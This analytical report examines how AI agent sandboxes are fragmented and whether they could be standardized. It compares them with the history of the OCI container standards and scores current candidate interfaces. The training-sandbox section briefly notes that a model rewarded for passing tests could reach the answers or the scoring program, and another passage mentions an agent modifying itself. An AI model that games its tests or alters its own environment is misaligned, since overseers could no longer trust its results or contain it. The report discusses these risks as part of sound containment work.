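Little of this points to fragmentation. People who have never considered a sandbox have not been put off by the number of sandboxes. The 11 people who knew of no good options may have been overwhelmed by the choices, or may never have looked. None of the published answers was "there are too many to choose from" or "my settings would not transfer", so we can't tell from the survey whether fragmentation deters people. Inattention and inconvenience explain more of the answers, and a supplier could address both without a standard by shipping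 a sandbox that works well and is on by default.

Fragmentation probably makes the inconvenience worse, because small teams keep solving the same problems separately. Prasakis ran 23 feature tests on five sandboxes. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, while microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. He designed both the tests and SideKernel, so the ranking matters less than how the features are spread across products. Only SideKernel let users paste an image from their Mac into a Claude session, and only Docker Sandboxes logged the websites the agent had contacted, so no single product offered both features. In microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, users had to choose which network ports to open before starting the sandbox, which is awkward for a developer who doesn't yet know which ports the project needs.

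### Is the research balkanized too?

Rashidi argued in July 2026 that the research operators might consult when choosing a sandbox is as divided as the sandboxes themselves. His review covers what he calls execution security, which means protecting the boundary between an agent's decisions and the machine that carries them out. He searched the web and the preprint server arXiv for terms such as "sandbox", "access control" and "coding agent", and revised the terms as he found new authors and vocabulary. He kept 39 papers from January 2023 onwards that dealt with this boundary, and checked each one's title, authors and main claim against its abstract page.

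Rashidi then assigned each paper to one of 17 categories, such as isolation designs, access control or network control. He reports that papers rarely cite work in other categories, and that nobody compares the different kinds of defence. None of the five isolation papers or the six access control papers tested its mechanism against one from the other group on a shared benchmark. Operators therefore cannot learn from these papers whether a stronger boundary or finer permissions would stop more of the same attacks, or whether using both would be better than either alone.

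The evidence for missing comparisons is fairly good, at least within these 39 papers, but the evidence about citations is much weaker. Rashidi doesn't report how many citations cross between categories, or how many one would expect. Eight of his categories contain a single paper, so any citation from one of those papers to another in the collection must cross categories. The field is also very new. Fourteen of the papers date from 2025 and 17 from 2026, and many could not have cited one another because they were written at the same time.

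Rashidi also has a chart in which categories that ought to be in contact score as similar, but he calculated the scores from his own judgements about what causes each problem. He acknowledges that his search may have missed relevant work and that an absent citation is only indirect evidence. "Balkanized" suggests groups that have split apart, while his review mostly describes a young field whose researchers have built many defences but compared few of them. He has released the list of papers, so somebody could test whether the field has split by counting the citations and allowing for publication dates.

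### Different jobs need different sandboxes

Some of the variety exists because agents do very different work. A sandbox on a laptop mainly protects one developer's files and logins, while a hosted service also has to keep its customers apart.

Sandboxes used for training have different requirements. Dina (2026) reports in *‘There will be a CPU crunch’* that about 70% of Daytona's revenue comes from post-training, in which AI companies improve a model by having it attempt tasks inside sandboxes. Such a sandbox may hold no personal files to steal, but a model rewarded for passing tests could gain from reaching the answers or the scoring program. Speed also matters more, because expensive processors wait while sandboxes start. Daytona's chief executive, Ivan Burazin, says the company is at least 36% faster at this work than Kubernetes, the container-management system that most teams start with.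 According to Rashidi, another system, DeltaBox, can save a sandbox's state and return to it in a few milliseconds by storing only what has changed. This helps someone running thousands of attempts from the same starting point much more than a developer who starts one sandbox in the morning.

Agents also need different operating systems. Many business applications run only on Windows, so Daytona built a Windows sandbox, and it has another with a graphics processor for 3D rendering and design work. SideKernel runs Linux, so it cannot test a native Mac application, but a sandbox based on Seatbelt can. A standard that required every sandbox to be a Linux microVM would exclude some of this work.

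However, different machines do not necessarily require different commands. InfoQ describes a Docker command-line tool that works with both local and hosted sandboxes, though Docker controls both and uses microVMs in each. This doesn't show that rival suppliers could agree on one interface, or that the same interface would suit training.

### The risk of standardizing too early

Sandbox designs are still changing quickly. Docker Sandboxes first appeared on 30 January 2026, and Docker's *Release notes* (2026) list breaking changes in version 0.53.0, from 11 November. One retired the built-in name for Google's Gemini agent, so scripts that use it must be edited. Helix notes that microsandbox's developers call it experimental and warn users to expect breaking changes.

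Developers still disagree about where the agent should run. Sprites puts it inside the sandbox. Willison considered doing the same but kept the agent outside, partly so that it could not modify itself or its immediate surroundings. This choice determines whether the sandbox needs a connection to the model and whose tools the policy has to cover. A standard written today could easily build in one arrangement before anyone has good evidence about which is safer.

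Policy languages are the clearest example of the danger of standardizing too early. If suppliers had agreed on one in the summer of 2026, they would probably have settled on lists of folders and hosts, because most products already offered those. That language could not have expressed the history-based rules that Amazon introduced with Strands Box in October, and suppliers that had just rebuilt their products around it would have had less reason to invent a better one. Mistakes in a standard also last longer than mistakes in a single product, because a standards body has to persuade every supplier to change and every customer to follow, whereas Docker can retire a bad name in one release.

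Versions and optional extensions reduce this risk, but an extension that only one supplier supports brings back the lock-in that the standard was meant to remove. The risk is also much smaller for simple operations. Suppliers already let customers create a sandbox, run a command, collect the output and delete the sandbox, and a better policy language would barely change those steps. The longer a standard for them is delayed, the more software customers write for private interfaces and will have to rewrite if they switch suppliers.

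## How did containers come to share a standard?

Containers came to share a standard because Docker's format was already dominant and other companies were strong enough to make Docker share control of it. Docker launched in March 2013. In June 2015 it gave its isolation engine to a neutral project, which published its first stable specifications in July 2017. These cover how to package and run a container, but they don't set a minimum for how well the container must confine the program inside it, and confinement matters most for an AI agent.

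### Docker and its first serious rival

Linux gained the features behind containers, such as namespaces and control groups, over several years. Docker described them as complicated and sometimes arcane, and it succeeded by combining them in one tool with an easy way to package software. The Open Container Initiative's *Industry Leaders Unite to Create Project for Open Container Standards* (2015) reports that by June 2015 every major Linux distribution and public cloud supported Docker's format, and people had downloaded Docker-based containers more than 500 million times in a year. It also calls Docker's technology the de facto standard. The document is a press release that lists Docker's public-relations agency as the contact, but Docker's rivals contributed statements to it, so they presumably found that description at least plausible.

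This success worried companies that had built on Docker. The code was open source, but Docker kept adding to its platform and, as Network Computing explains, could have changed the engine in ways that shut those companies out. One of them was CoreOS, which made a lightweight version of Linux for servers that run containers. In December 2014 CoreOS released a competing engine called Rocket, later renamed rkt. OStatic's *CoreOS Team Develops Rocket, Breaks with Docker* quotes the company's complaint that Docker had become "one monolithic binary running primarily as root on your server", meaning a single large program that runs mostly with full administrative powers.

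CoreOS also published a specification called App Container, or appc. It covered an image format, an engine and a way to find images, and CoreOS expected engines other than Rocket to adopt it (pkg.go.dev, *Rocket*). Docker's founder, Solomon Hykes, replied that Docker was becoming more modular and would keep clustering (managing many machines together) out of its main program (InfoQ, 2014).

appc soon had serious backers. Pivotal joined within days, and SiliconANGLE lists Google, VMware, Red Hat and Apcera as supporters by June 2015. Some of this support was cautious. Red Hat helped to write the specification but warned customers not to conclude that it considered appc ready for business use. CoreOS then gave up control of appc, which made it harder to dismiss as one company's project. Kelsey Hightower, then at CoreOS, told Data Center Knowledge that he did not expect a single winner, because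 there would always be several standards for everything.

### The bargain of June 2015

On 22 June 2015, at Docker's conference, Docker and 20 other organizations, including CoreOS, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Red Hat, announced the Open Container Project under the Linux Foundation. A month later the project became the Open Container Initiative, as reported in eWeek's *Open Container Project Gets New Name, Sees Member Growth* (2015).

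Docker donated libcontainer, the code it used to create containers, with the changes needed to run it separately from the rest of Docker. This became runc, the reference implementation of the new specification. Docker estimated that the donated code made up about 5% of its code base. It kept developers' everyday tools and the tools for managing containers across many machines. Docker compared the low-level format to the width of train tracks, saying that companies had little reason to argue over it when they could compete to build better engines. It also declined to standardize areas where people still disagreed about the right approach.

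The other companies shared control with Docker. Only two of libcontainer's seven maintainers worked for Docker, and two prominent appc maintainers, from CoreOS and Red Hat, joined the group.

The founders hoped to publish a draft within three months, but the first stable version took just under 25 months. Docker had promised in 2015 to donate its image format as well as its engine, but the OCI did not announce an image format project until 14 April 2016 (Kerner, 2016, *Container Standardization Efforts Advance With Image Specification*). Work on the distribution specification, which covers how software uploads images to a registry and downloads them, began two years later. It too started from a Docker protocol (Evans, 2018, *Open Container Initiative Continues Momentum with New Members*). The version dates below come from the Open Container Initiative's *Release notices*.

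| Specification | What it covers | Work announced | Version 1.0 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Running an unpacked container | 22 June 2015 | 19 July 2017 | 1.3.0, 4 November 2025 |
| Image | Packaging the container's files | 14 April 2016 | 19 July 2017 | 1.1.1, 2 April 2025 |
| Distribution | Uploading and downloading images | 9 April 2018 | 5 May 2021 | 1.1.1, 1 March 2025 |

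### From an image to a running container

"Runtime" is the container developers' word for an isolation engine. The engine does not deal with images directly, so running one takes two stages.

An image's manifest contains its own format version and type, and points to one configuration file and an ordered list of layers. Each layer is a set of changes to a file system. For the coding agent's tests, one layer might hold a basic Linux system, the next a compiler and the next the project's libraries. The configuration file records the order of the layers, along with settings such as the default command. An optional index lists several manifests, for instance one for each type of processor.

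The manifest identifies each file by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so an altered layer no longer matches its digest. Quarkslab prints a manifest whose configuration entry gives a type, a size of 1,472 bytes and a digest. The manifest uses Docker's type labels, but its field names match those in the OCI's format, which shows how closely the standard followed Docker.

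In the first stage, a program such as containerd downloads the image, unpacks the layers into a directory and writes a file called `config.json`. The directory and the file together form a bundle. The Open Container Initiative's runtime specification defines what the file can contain, and the main parts would apply to the coding agent like this:

| Part of `config.json` | What it sets | Example for the agent's test run |
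|---|---|---|
| `root` and `mounts` | The container's file system and any extra directories | The unpacked image, plus the cloned repository |
| `process` | The command, user, environment variables and administrative powers | The test command, run as an ordinary user |
| `namespaces` | Which resources the container sees separately from the host | Its own list of processes and its own network |
| `resources` | Limits on memory, processor time and number of processes | Enough memory for the tests |
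| `seccomp` | Which system calls to block | Calls that the tests never need |
| `hooks` | Other programs to run at fixed points | A program that connects the network |

In the second stage, runc takes the bundle and turns it into a running container:

1. `runc create` reads `config.json` and sets up the namespaces, directories and limits. It does not run the tests yet.
2. runc runs any hooks for this point, such as the one that connects the network. If a hook fails, runc stops the container.
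3. `runc start` runs the test command.
4. The tests finish, or the operator ends them early with `runc kill`.
5. `runc delete` removes everything that the first step created.

Different engines can take the same bundle and respond to the same operations. The containerd Book's *runc Lifecycle* compares four such engines. crun, written in C, and youki, written in Rust, do roughly what runc does. gVisor sends the tests' system calls to its userspace kernel. Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine, and a helper program inside it runs the tests. The specification allows all four because it doesn't prescribe a kind of boundary. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Runtime Spec v1.3* (2025) added hardware settings for virtual machines and support for FreeBSD's own form of container.

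### Kubernetes makes the engines interchangeable

The container-management system Kubernetes added another common interface because its developers had built support for Docker and rkt directly into the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each machine. Anyone who wanted to add another engine had to understand the kubelet's internal code, which kept changing (Kubernetes, 2016).

On 19 December 2016, Kubernetes introduced the Container Runtime Interface (CRI) as an early test version. The kubelet uses it to send standard requests to a separate program. One request creates a "pod sandbox", the shared environment for a group of containers. Others create, start, stop and remove containers inside it, run commands in them, or download images. By design, the pod sandbox can be a virtual machine or a set of Linux namespaces. The CRI became the default in the next release, Kubernetes 1.6.

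The CRI and the OCI specifications work at different levels, and the OCI does not own the CRI. The kubelet uses the CRI to send requests to containerd or CRI-O, a smaller alternative. That program then passes an OCI bundle to runc, Kata or another engine. An operator can therefore replace the program at either level without rebuilding Kubernetes.

The designers of the CRI had considered handing each engine the full description of what the user wanted and letting the engine work out the steps. This would have made the interface much simpler, but they rejected it, partly because the description was still changing quickly and every engine would have had to reimplement each new feature. They settled on small commands and kept the fast-changing parts inside Kubernetes.

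### What critics said

Hightower, who had moved to Google, wanted the OCI to standardize the image format completely so that companies could build on top of it. According to *Container Format Dispute on Twitter Shows Disparities Between Docker and the Community*, Hykes answered in 2016 that the format was too new and evolving too fast to standardize. The opinion piece *Save the Whale* took Docker's side.

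The OCI published a stable image format in 2017 and did not issue version 1.1 until February 2024, so the format changed little for more than six years. The release dates are consistent with two explanations: the format may have matured between 2016 and 2017, or the need to agree on every change may have slowed its development.

Other critics thought the OCI had too little power over Docker. Cloud Native Now's *Forking Docker* reports that Red Hat's Daniel Riek accused Docker of resisting efforts to base its engine on the OCI's standard. That summer Docker had also built its clustering tool, Swarm, into its main product, despite what Hykes had written in 2014. Some of Docker's partners, which sold competing tools, began to discuss a fork. According to Fortune (2016), Red Hat did not want to take part in one and argued that the OCI should drive the standard so that no single company dominated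 it.

When version 1.0 appeared, critics objected that it favoured Docker after all. LinuxInsider's *CoreOS, OCI Unveil Controversial Open Container Industry Standard* reports that some would have preferred a different model to Docker's format. Their objection was reasonable, but a format nobody used would have been much harder to spread. The promised portability also had limits, since a Windows container still needs a Windows machine, as Network Computing points out.

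### Why the companies agreed

Docker's dominance made agreement easier. Customers already used its format, so the companies mainly had to settle who would control it, rather than invent a format or choose among many.

appc gave Docker a reason to share that control. Without it, Docker could have kept its de facto standard to itself. With Google, Red Hat and VMware behind an alternative, it risked a split that would have hurt the many tools built around its format. appc may also have improved the result. In Phillips and Burt (2017), in *CNI, CRI, and OCI*, a table compares four image formats. Docker's first format, from 2013, did not identify content by digest and had no signatures. appc offered both in December 2014, Docker's next format offered both in April 2015, and so did the OCI's. Phillips and Burt worked for CoreOS, and the order of events does not prove that Docker was responding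 to appc, but it is consistent with that.

The Linux Foundation gave competitors a place to work together that none of them owned. It also helped legally, because each new version of a specification triggers patent commitments from every OCI member. Those commitments matter to a company about to build a product on technology its competitors helped design.

runc meant that nobody had to wait for the text. Docker Engine 1.11 already used it in 2016, and Cloud Foundry, another platform for running applications, adopted it as its main Linux engine that October, nine months before the specification was stable. The image format had no such head start. According to the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Support Comes to Open Source Docker Registry* (2018), registries and tools that already handled Docker's format had to add support for the OCI's. runc did not reach version 1.0 itself until June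 2021, so companies relied on the program for years before its maintainers called it finished.

Large buyers wanted a standard too. Goldman Sachs was a founding member, and Red Hat said its customers were asking for one. Kubernetes probably mattered more later. Its CRI appeared 18 months after the OCI's founding, so it cannot explain why companies joined in 2015, but it helps explain why the specifications stayed in use. In the Linux Foundation's *Open Container Initiative (OCI) Releases v1.0 of Container Standards* (2017), Google and CoreOS say they are working to bring the new specifications to Kubernetes. An engine that supported the specifications could then reach Kubernetes's users.

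This is only one case, so it can't establish which of these conditions were necessary. Most of the evidence about motives also comes from companies that describe their own actions as generous.

### What the OCI left out

A conforming engine can run a program with nearly all protections off, because most of the protections in `config.json` are optional. The file can omit the limits on administrative powers, the seccomp filter and the setting that stops a program from gaining new privileges. If it omits a namespace, the container shares the host's. Without a network namespace, for example, the coding agent's tests would use the host's own network connections. Products such as Docker normally fill in safer defaults, but a competing product can use different ones.

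The specification's full example includes a seccomp filter that allows every system call except two, one that looks up the current directory and one that changes a file's permissions. The example is meant to illustrate the fields, not to give security advice, but it is a valid configuration.

The OCI's rule that creation must fail if the engine cannot apply a restriction covers only settings that the engine recognizes. An engine must ignore any property it does not know, with at most a log message, so a misspelled protection can go unapplied. The specification's maintainers had to work around this when they added settings that translate file ownership between host and container. They recommended an accompanying mount option, partly so that older engines would not silently ignore the new settings, as Debian's *config.md* shows.

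`config.json` also has no field for listing permitted network destinations. It can give a container its own network namespace and, since version 1.3, move one of the host's network devices into the container. The Container Network Interface, a separate specification that grew out of rkt, covers how to connect containers to a network. An operator who wants the coding agent to reach only the package registry has to enforce that with something else.

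The OCI did not define any special treatment for credentials, such as the credential proxies that several agent sandboxes now have. An operator can put an API key in an environment variable, but every program in the test run can then read it.

The OCI also did not define a record of what ran. An engine must be able to report a container's current state, including its identifier, status and bundle location, but it does not have to keep the kind of history an auditor would need.

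These omissions helped the companies agree. The 2015 press release lists security among the project's values, but the aim was to let the same software run anywhere, and the founders deliberately kept the scope small. If they had required a separate kernel, the specification would have excluded runc, the program they were giving away. They also treated a container mostly as a package for software that its operator had chosen to run. A coding agent runs software that nobody has chosen in advance, so an agent sandbox that copied only the OCI's approach would be portable but not necessarily safe.

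### Do the same conditions hold for agent sandboxes?

The only dominant format for agent sandboxes is the image format they inherited from the OCI. No supplier's method of creating a sandbox, sending it commands or writing its policy is as dominant as Docker's format was in 2015. Even products that use Apple's Seatbelt each have their own settings. Claude Code may be the closest to being dominant among coding agents, but its popularity does not mean that other developers copy its sandbox rules.

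Agent sandboxes also lack a bargain between a leader and a rival. Amazon, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Docker and many smaller companies have their own sandboxes, but none controls a standard that the others depend on, so none can settle the rivalry by giving up that control. That could change quickly if one interface became more widely used than the others, and several candidates now exist.

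Neutral foundations are easy to find, and the Agentic AI Foundation already hosts a project that offers a common interface, but a neutral host does not guarantee agreement. Docker and its critics were still arguing over the image format a year after the OCI was founded.

There is also plenty of working open-source code, including gVisor, Firecracker, bubblewrap, microsandbox, OpenShell and Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, but the companies that publish it have mostly kept control of it. By contrast, when Docker published runc in 2015, it accepted maintainers from other companies and gave up ownership of the project. Docker now keeps Docker Sandboxes closed, and Daytona has withdrawn code that used to be public.

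Sandbox companies also have different incentives from Docker's. runc came from about 5% of Docker's code, and Docker expected to earn its money from the other 95%. For a company that sells sandboxes, isolation and policy are much closer to the whole product. It would lose less by giving away the commands for creating and deleting a sandbox, since customers rarely choose a supplier for those. The CRI's designers made a similar division when they standardized small commands and left out the fast-changing description of a pod.

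Kubernetes could bring some hosted sandboxes to a shared interface, as it did with container engines. Large companies already run it, and the CRI already supports both virtual machines and containers. It is less useful to a developer who runs a coding agent on a laptop. In that case, the agent's maker is in the best position to set an interface, because the agent controls where its commands run. Gemini CLI and Hermes already let users choose among several kinds of sandbox. If the maker of a widely used agent published a stable interface for plugging in any sandbox, sandbox suppliers would have a strong reason to support it, much as engine developers had with the CRI. But Anthropic and OpenAI also build their own sandboxes, and might not want to make those easy to replace.

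Of the five conditions, agent sandboxes clearly meet one, the neutral foundation. They partly meet three, with a shared image format, open code that companies still control, and an orchestrator that covers only some of the work. They lack the fifth, a dominant supplier under pressure from a credible rival. They have also had less time than containers, which took 27 months from Docker's launch to the founding agreement and 52 months to the first stable specifications. Most of the agent sandboxes on Prasakis's list first appeared within about a year. The lack of an agreement by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that there will never be one.

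## Is a common interface for agent sandboxes emerging?

Common interfaces for creating sandboxes and running commands in them now exist, but most suppliers have not adopted any of them. Two projects, OpenSandbox and Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, are well ahead of the rest. OpenSandbox offers one web interface to sandboxes that run on Docker or Kubernetes, while Kubernetes Agent Sandbox lets a Kubernetes cluster manage sandboxes directly. They overlap, but an operator can also run one on top of the other. Both let the operator choose the isolation engine, so two suppliers could offer the same interface with very different protection.

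### OpenSandbox

Alibaba published OpenSandbox in late 2025 and later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also hosts the Model Context Protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced on 22 October that it had accepted the project, along with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Xiaobin Xu, who heads development infrastructure at Alibaba, said Alibaba did not want a single company to define OpenSandbox's future. The handover is not quite finished. PyTorchKR's *Docker와 Kubernetes를 같은 API로 다루는 에이전트 샌드박스 OpenSandbox, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026) reports that the code has left Alibaba's GitHub account, but several of the packages that developers install still carry Alibaba's name.

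The Agentic AI Foundation's acceptance of OpenSandbox does not prove that many people use it. The foundation used to admit only projects with wide production use, but its technical chief, Manik Surtani, explains in *Catch Them Early* that it has added an entry phase for sound but early projects. This phase is called Sandbox but is unrelated to agent sandboxes. The October announcements don't specify OpenSandbox's phase.

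The specification consists of four files in OpenAPI, a machine-readable format for describing web interfaces. OpenSandbox's developers treat these files as authoritative and generate parts of the client libraries from them. The lifecycle interface creates, lists, pauses, resumes and deletes sandboxes. The execution interface runs commands and handles files inside a sandbox. The egress interface reads and changes the rules on outgoing network traffic, and the diagnostics interface provides logs and events.

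A coding agent that has to fix a bug and return a patch would use the first two as follows. The client here is the agent or the software that coordinates it.

1. The client sends `POST /v1/sandboxes` with an image, a start command, resource limits and a lifetime. In one sample request, OpenSandbox's documentation asks for a Python 3.11 image, half a processor core, 512 MiB of memory and one hour.
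2. The server replies at once with an identifier and the state `Pending`, and creates the sandbox in the background. The client checks back until the state is `Running`, or `Failed` with a reason.
3. The client asks the server for the network address of `execd`, a small program that OpenSandbox puts in every sandbox.
4. The client sends `git clone`, the installation command and the test command to `execd`, which runs them and streams the output back.
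5. The client downloads the patch through `execd`'s file operations.
6. The client deletes the sandbox, or the server does so when the lifetime ends.

OpenSandbox adds `execd` when the sandbox starts, so operators can use ordinary OCI images. On Docker, the server copies `execd` and a launcher into the container. On Kubernetes, a short-lived setup container copies `execd` into a volume that the main container can read. `execd` can keep shell sessions open, run code in Jupyter notebooks, and measure processor and memory use.

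Each OpenSandbox server uses one backend, which the operator selects in a settings file. The Docker backend manages containers on a single machine, so it would work on a developer's laptop. The Kubernetes backend passes each request to one of two "workload providers". The default is OpenSandbox's own BatchSandbox, and the alternative is Kubernetes Agent Sandbox.

The same request can have different effects on different backends. When the client pauses a sandbox on Docker, Docker freezes the running programs and can later resume them. With BatchSandbox, the server saves the sandbox's files as an OCI image, releases the machine's resources and later starts a new container from that image. The coding agent's files survive either way, but a development server it had left running would survive only on Docker. Anyone writing a conformance test would have to decide which of these behaviours counts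 as a correct pause. Saving a snapshot through the public interface works only on Docker so far.

OpenSandbox's interface is also still changing. In April 2026, its specification required a lifetime for every sandbox and an access token for every request to `execd`. By June, operators could omit the lifetime and delete sandboxes by hand, and by August the token was optional. Between March and October, the project added a command-line tool, a credential vault and a Firecracker-based option.

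### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox began as a Kubernetes project under SIG Apps, the special interest group for running applications. Ecosyste.ms dates its code repository to 12 August 2025. Google presented it that autumn at the North American Kubernetes conference, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Agent Sandbox for secure AI agents on Kubernetes*.

Kubernetes users describe what should exist, and programs called controllers create and maintain it. Kubernetes already had resource types for groups of interchangeable servers, but an agent needs one long-lived workspace that may be idle for hours. Operators could build this from three existing resources per agent, but Kubernetes's developers call that an "operational nightmare" at scale. Agent Sandbox replaces those three with one `Sandbox` resource and adds three other resources for managing sandboxes in bulk.

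| Resource | What it does |
|---|---|
| `Sandbox` | Runs one pod with a stable network name and, optionally, storage that outlives the pod |
| `SandboxTemplate` | Describes a kind of sandbox once, with its network rules and what a user may change |
| `SandboxWarmPool` | Keeps a chosen number of sandboxes from one template started and waiting |
| `SandboxClaim` | Takes a waiting sandbox from a pool and assigns it to a user or agent |

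For the coding agent, a platform team might write a template that names an image with the right compiler, and a pool that keeps ten sandboxes ready. When a job arrives, the agent's software submits a claim, the controller hands over one of the ten, and the pool starts a replacement. By default, templates reject claims that add their own environment variables or storage. If a template allows such a claim, it has to wait for a new sandbox, because Kubernetes fixes those settings when a pod starts.

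An operator can also suspend a `Sandbox`. The controller then terminates the pod but keeps its storage, so the agent's running programs are lost, as with BatchSandbox.

By default, if the platform team updates a warm pool's template to replace a vulnerable library, the waiting sandboxes keep the old library, and the next few claims receive them. Security teams could easily miss this. The platform team can avoid it by selecting the `Recreate` strategy, which replaces waiting sandboxes immediately, or by deleting them by hand. Changes to the template's network rules do reach existing sandboxes.

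Agent Sandbox's templates restrict network access by default. Only the project's own router can connect to the sandbox, and the sandbox can reach the public internet but not internal addresses or the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. The controller also leaves out the token that a pod normally receives for controlling the cluster. Agent Sandbox applies neither of these protections to a `Sandbox` created without a template.

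Agent Sandbox's *Overview* describes the project as an orchestrator that delegates isolation to engines such as gVisor or Kata Containers. The operator selects one through RuntimeClass, an existing Kubernetes setting that refers to an engine installed on the cluster's machines. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, gVisor needs no special changes for this because it is OCI-compatible. But the *Overview*'s starter example doesn't set a RuntimeClass, so on a typical cluster, a user who copied it would get an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel.

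Agent Sandbox is at version 1.0.2, but its interface is at `v1beta1`, and Kubernetes beta interfaces can still change in incompatible ways. The most recent change, to `v1beta1`, came in a June 2026 release candidate that could not convert existing sandboxes, so users had to install it in a clean environment. Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox CRDs*, the reference for Google's hosted version, still lists a `replicas` setting for a `Sandbox`, but the project's `v1beta1` reference does not, so a settings file written for one version may fail on the other.

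### Running commands inside the sandbox

Agent Sandbox's `Sandbox` resource gives the coding agent a running pod, but it doesn't define how to run the tests there. The project's developers wrote separate client libraries in Python and Go to do that. In issue 539 of the project's repository, they warned that the libraries could start to behave differently, for example when reading part of a file.

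The issue proposed a common definition of the messages, written in Protocol Buffers, a language-neutral format that tools can check for breaking changes. It also called for written rules on behaviour that such a definition cannot capture:

- which file paths a client may use, so that a request cannot reach outside the intended directory
- how much output a command may return before it exhausts the controller's memory
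- how often and how quickly to retry after a network failure
- what to call each item in performance traces, so that traces from both libraries match

KEP-539.2, a Kubernetes enhancement proposal, covers a standard runtime interface. "Runtime" here means the program inside the sandbox that accepts commands, such as `execd` in OpenSandbox, rather than the isolation engine. Agent Sandbox's documentation now includes a versioned Runtime API for client libraries and for other developers who want to build compatible runtimes.

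The plan in issue 539 included a file called `CONFORMANCE.md`. Such a file could state what a compatible program must do, but someone would still have to write tests and run them on other people's programs.

### Published speeds

Suppliers compete heavily on how quickly a sandbox becomes available. The *sandbox-operator* from cocoonstack, a separate program that implements Agent Sandbox's interface with microVMs, has the shortest of the published times here.

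| System | Published figure | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSandbox | 64 ms median to create a sandbox | Two-machine cluster, caches already filled, one request at a time |
| Kubernetes without a warm pool | About 1 second of overhead for a new pod | Not given |
| Google's hosted Agent Sandbox | Under 1 second, up to 90% better than a cold start | Warm pool; no other details |
| cocoonstack | About 33 ms median to obtain a microVM | The microVM is already running in a pool |

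These figures are not a fair way to rank the systems. cocoonstack's developers compare their 33 milliseconds with the 150 that E2B publishes, but the cocoonstack figure is the time to hand over a machine that is already set up, while the E2B figure is the time to start a sandbox.

OpenSandbox's developers also published a much worse result, in which only 51 of 100 requests succeeded when the test sent 20 at once. The cluster had just two machines and may have run out of capacity, so this doesn't show that the software was at fault. Still, a company that trains models by starting thousands of sandboxes would learn more from this test than from the first.

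### Smaller contenders

Willison's three prototypes, which the company Prime Radiant published in November 2026, use the same protocols but very different isolation engines. One boots Alpine Linux on v86, an emulated PC that runs in WebAssembly. It can run ordinary Linux programs, but it is a 32-bit machine. Another prototype uses Apple's container software, and the third uses Microsoft's Quicksand with the QEMU virtual machine monitor. Willison provides instructions for connecting Claude Code, Codex and Pi to any of the three.

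This is good evidence that an interface for sending commands doesn't have to depend on the engine. It is weaker evidence that the protocols could become a standard, because one company wrote all three servers and nobody has yet shown that an outsider could build another from a description alone.

Docker is trying to standardize the policy instead of the commands. Each of its Sandbox Kits is an OCI image that contains an agent and a statement of what the agent may access. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec*, Docker published version 3 of the specification in September 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. A team can sign and version the permissions like any other part of the image. The team's tools can automatically approve an update to the coding agent if its access stays the same, but an update that requires access to another network destination needs a review.

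*Docker Commits to Bringing the Sandbox Kit Spec to the CNCF* (2026) reports that Docker has committed to taking the specification to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the Linux Foundation body that hosts Kubernetes. Docker made a similar donation with runc in 2015, but it is keeping the product that enforces the kits' permissions closed. Kits will be portable only if other suppliers write their own enforcement, and those suppliers may face the same differences between engines that make policies hard to move today.

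E2B's client library could become a de facto standard. Customers have already written software that uses it, so a rival that supports the same library can win them without making them rewrite that software. One platform advertises "seamless compatibility with E2B clients". It is also called Agent Sandbox, but it is separate from the Kubernetes project of that name and is only at version 0.0.5. One early-stage rival is not enough to make the library a standard. If many more supported it, they would depend on E2B, which could change the library whenever it liked, much as container companies depended on Docker before 2015.

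### How the candidates score

The table applies six tests to each candidate. "None known" means there is no public sign of one, which doesn't prove that none exists.

| Candidate | Written specification | Neutral governance | Independent implementations | Conformance tests | Adoption by competing vendors | Stable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSandbox | Yes, four OpenAPI files | Yes, since October 2026 | None known | None known | Slight | No; server at 0.2.0 in June 2026 |
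| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox | Yes, resource definitions and a Runtime API | Yes, SIG Apps | One, from cocoonstack | A document planned | Yes, including Nvidia and Alibaba | Partly; release 1.0.2, interface in beta |
| Prime Radiant's protocols | Shared protocols | No | None known; all three servers are its own | None known | None known | No, prototypes |
| Docker's Sandbox Kits | Yes, version 3 | Promised, at the CNCF | None known | None known | Statements of support | Unclear |
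| E2B's client library | Public code, which E2B controls | No | At least one | None known | One small rival | E2B decides |

Kubernetes Agent Sandbox is the leading candidate, mainly because other companies have built on it. Nvidia's OpenShell added support for `v1beta1` in June 2026 and kept support for the older version because operators were still using both (TaylorMutch, 2026, *feat(kubernetes): support agent-sandbox v1beta1*). The Kata Containers community also has an integration. cocoonstack's developers say their program implements the complete interface, including both versions, which suggests that the specification is clear enough for someone else to build from.

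Adoption figures from users are scarcer. Agentic AI's *Kubernetes Agent Sandbox*, a third-party guide, reports that the number of sandboxes on Google's hosted version grew 16-fold in under five months after the preview. Without the starting number, we can't tell how many sandboxes that is.

OpenSandbox has the more complete specification of what an agent does in a sandbox, but few outside projects seem to have adopted it. Crabbox, a tool that runs developers' commands on remote machines, offers OpenSandbox as one of its providers, so it is a user of the interface. It would be much stronger evidence of adoption if a rival such as E2B or Daytona accepted OpenSandbox's requests on its own servers, but neither appears to do so.

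None of the five has a published conformance test, so each supplier can decide for itself what "compatible" means. Two systems can accept identical requests and still differ considerably, as OpenSandbox's own backends do.

### Do the two leaders compete?

OpenSandbox and Agent Sandbox can work together or compete, depending on the arrangement. OpenSandbox can use Agent Sandbox as its Kubernetes provider, so a request to start the coding agent's tests could pass through both. OpenSandbox's server would receive the request and create a `Sandbox` resource. Agent Sandbox's controller would turn that resource into a pod, and the cluster's container software would start the pod with gVisor or Kata. Agents would then use OpenSandbox as their interface and clusters would use Agent Sandbox, a division somewhat like the one between the Container Runtime Interface and the OCI specifications.

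OpenSandbox's developers have not fully committed to that division. Their default provider is still BatchSandbox, which has its own warm pools. Some OpenSandbox features, such as pausing by saving an image, depend on BatchSandbox. An operator who switched providers would keep the agent's code but might lose some of the behaviour that code relied on.

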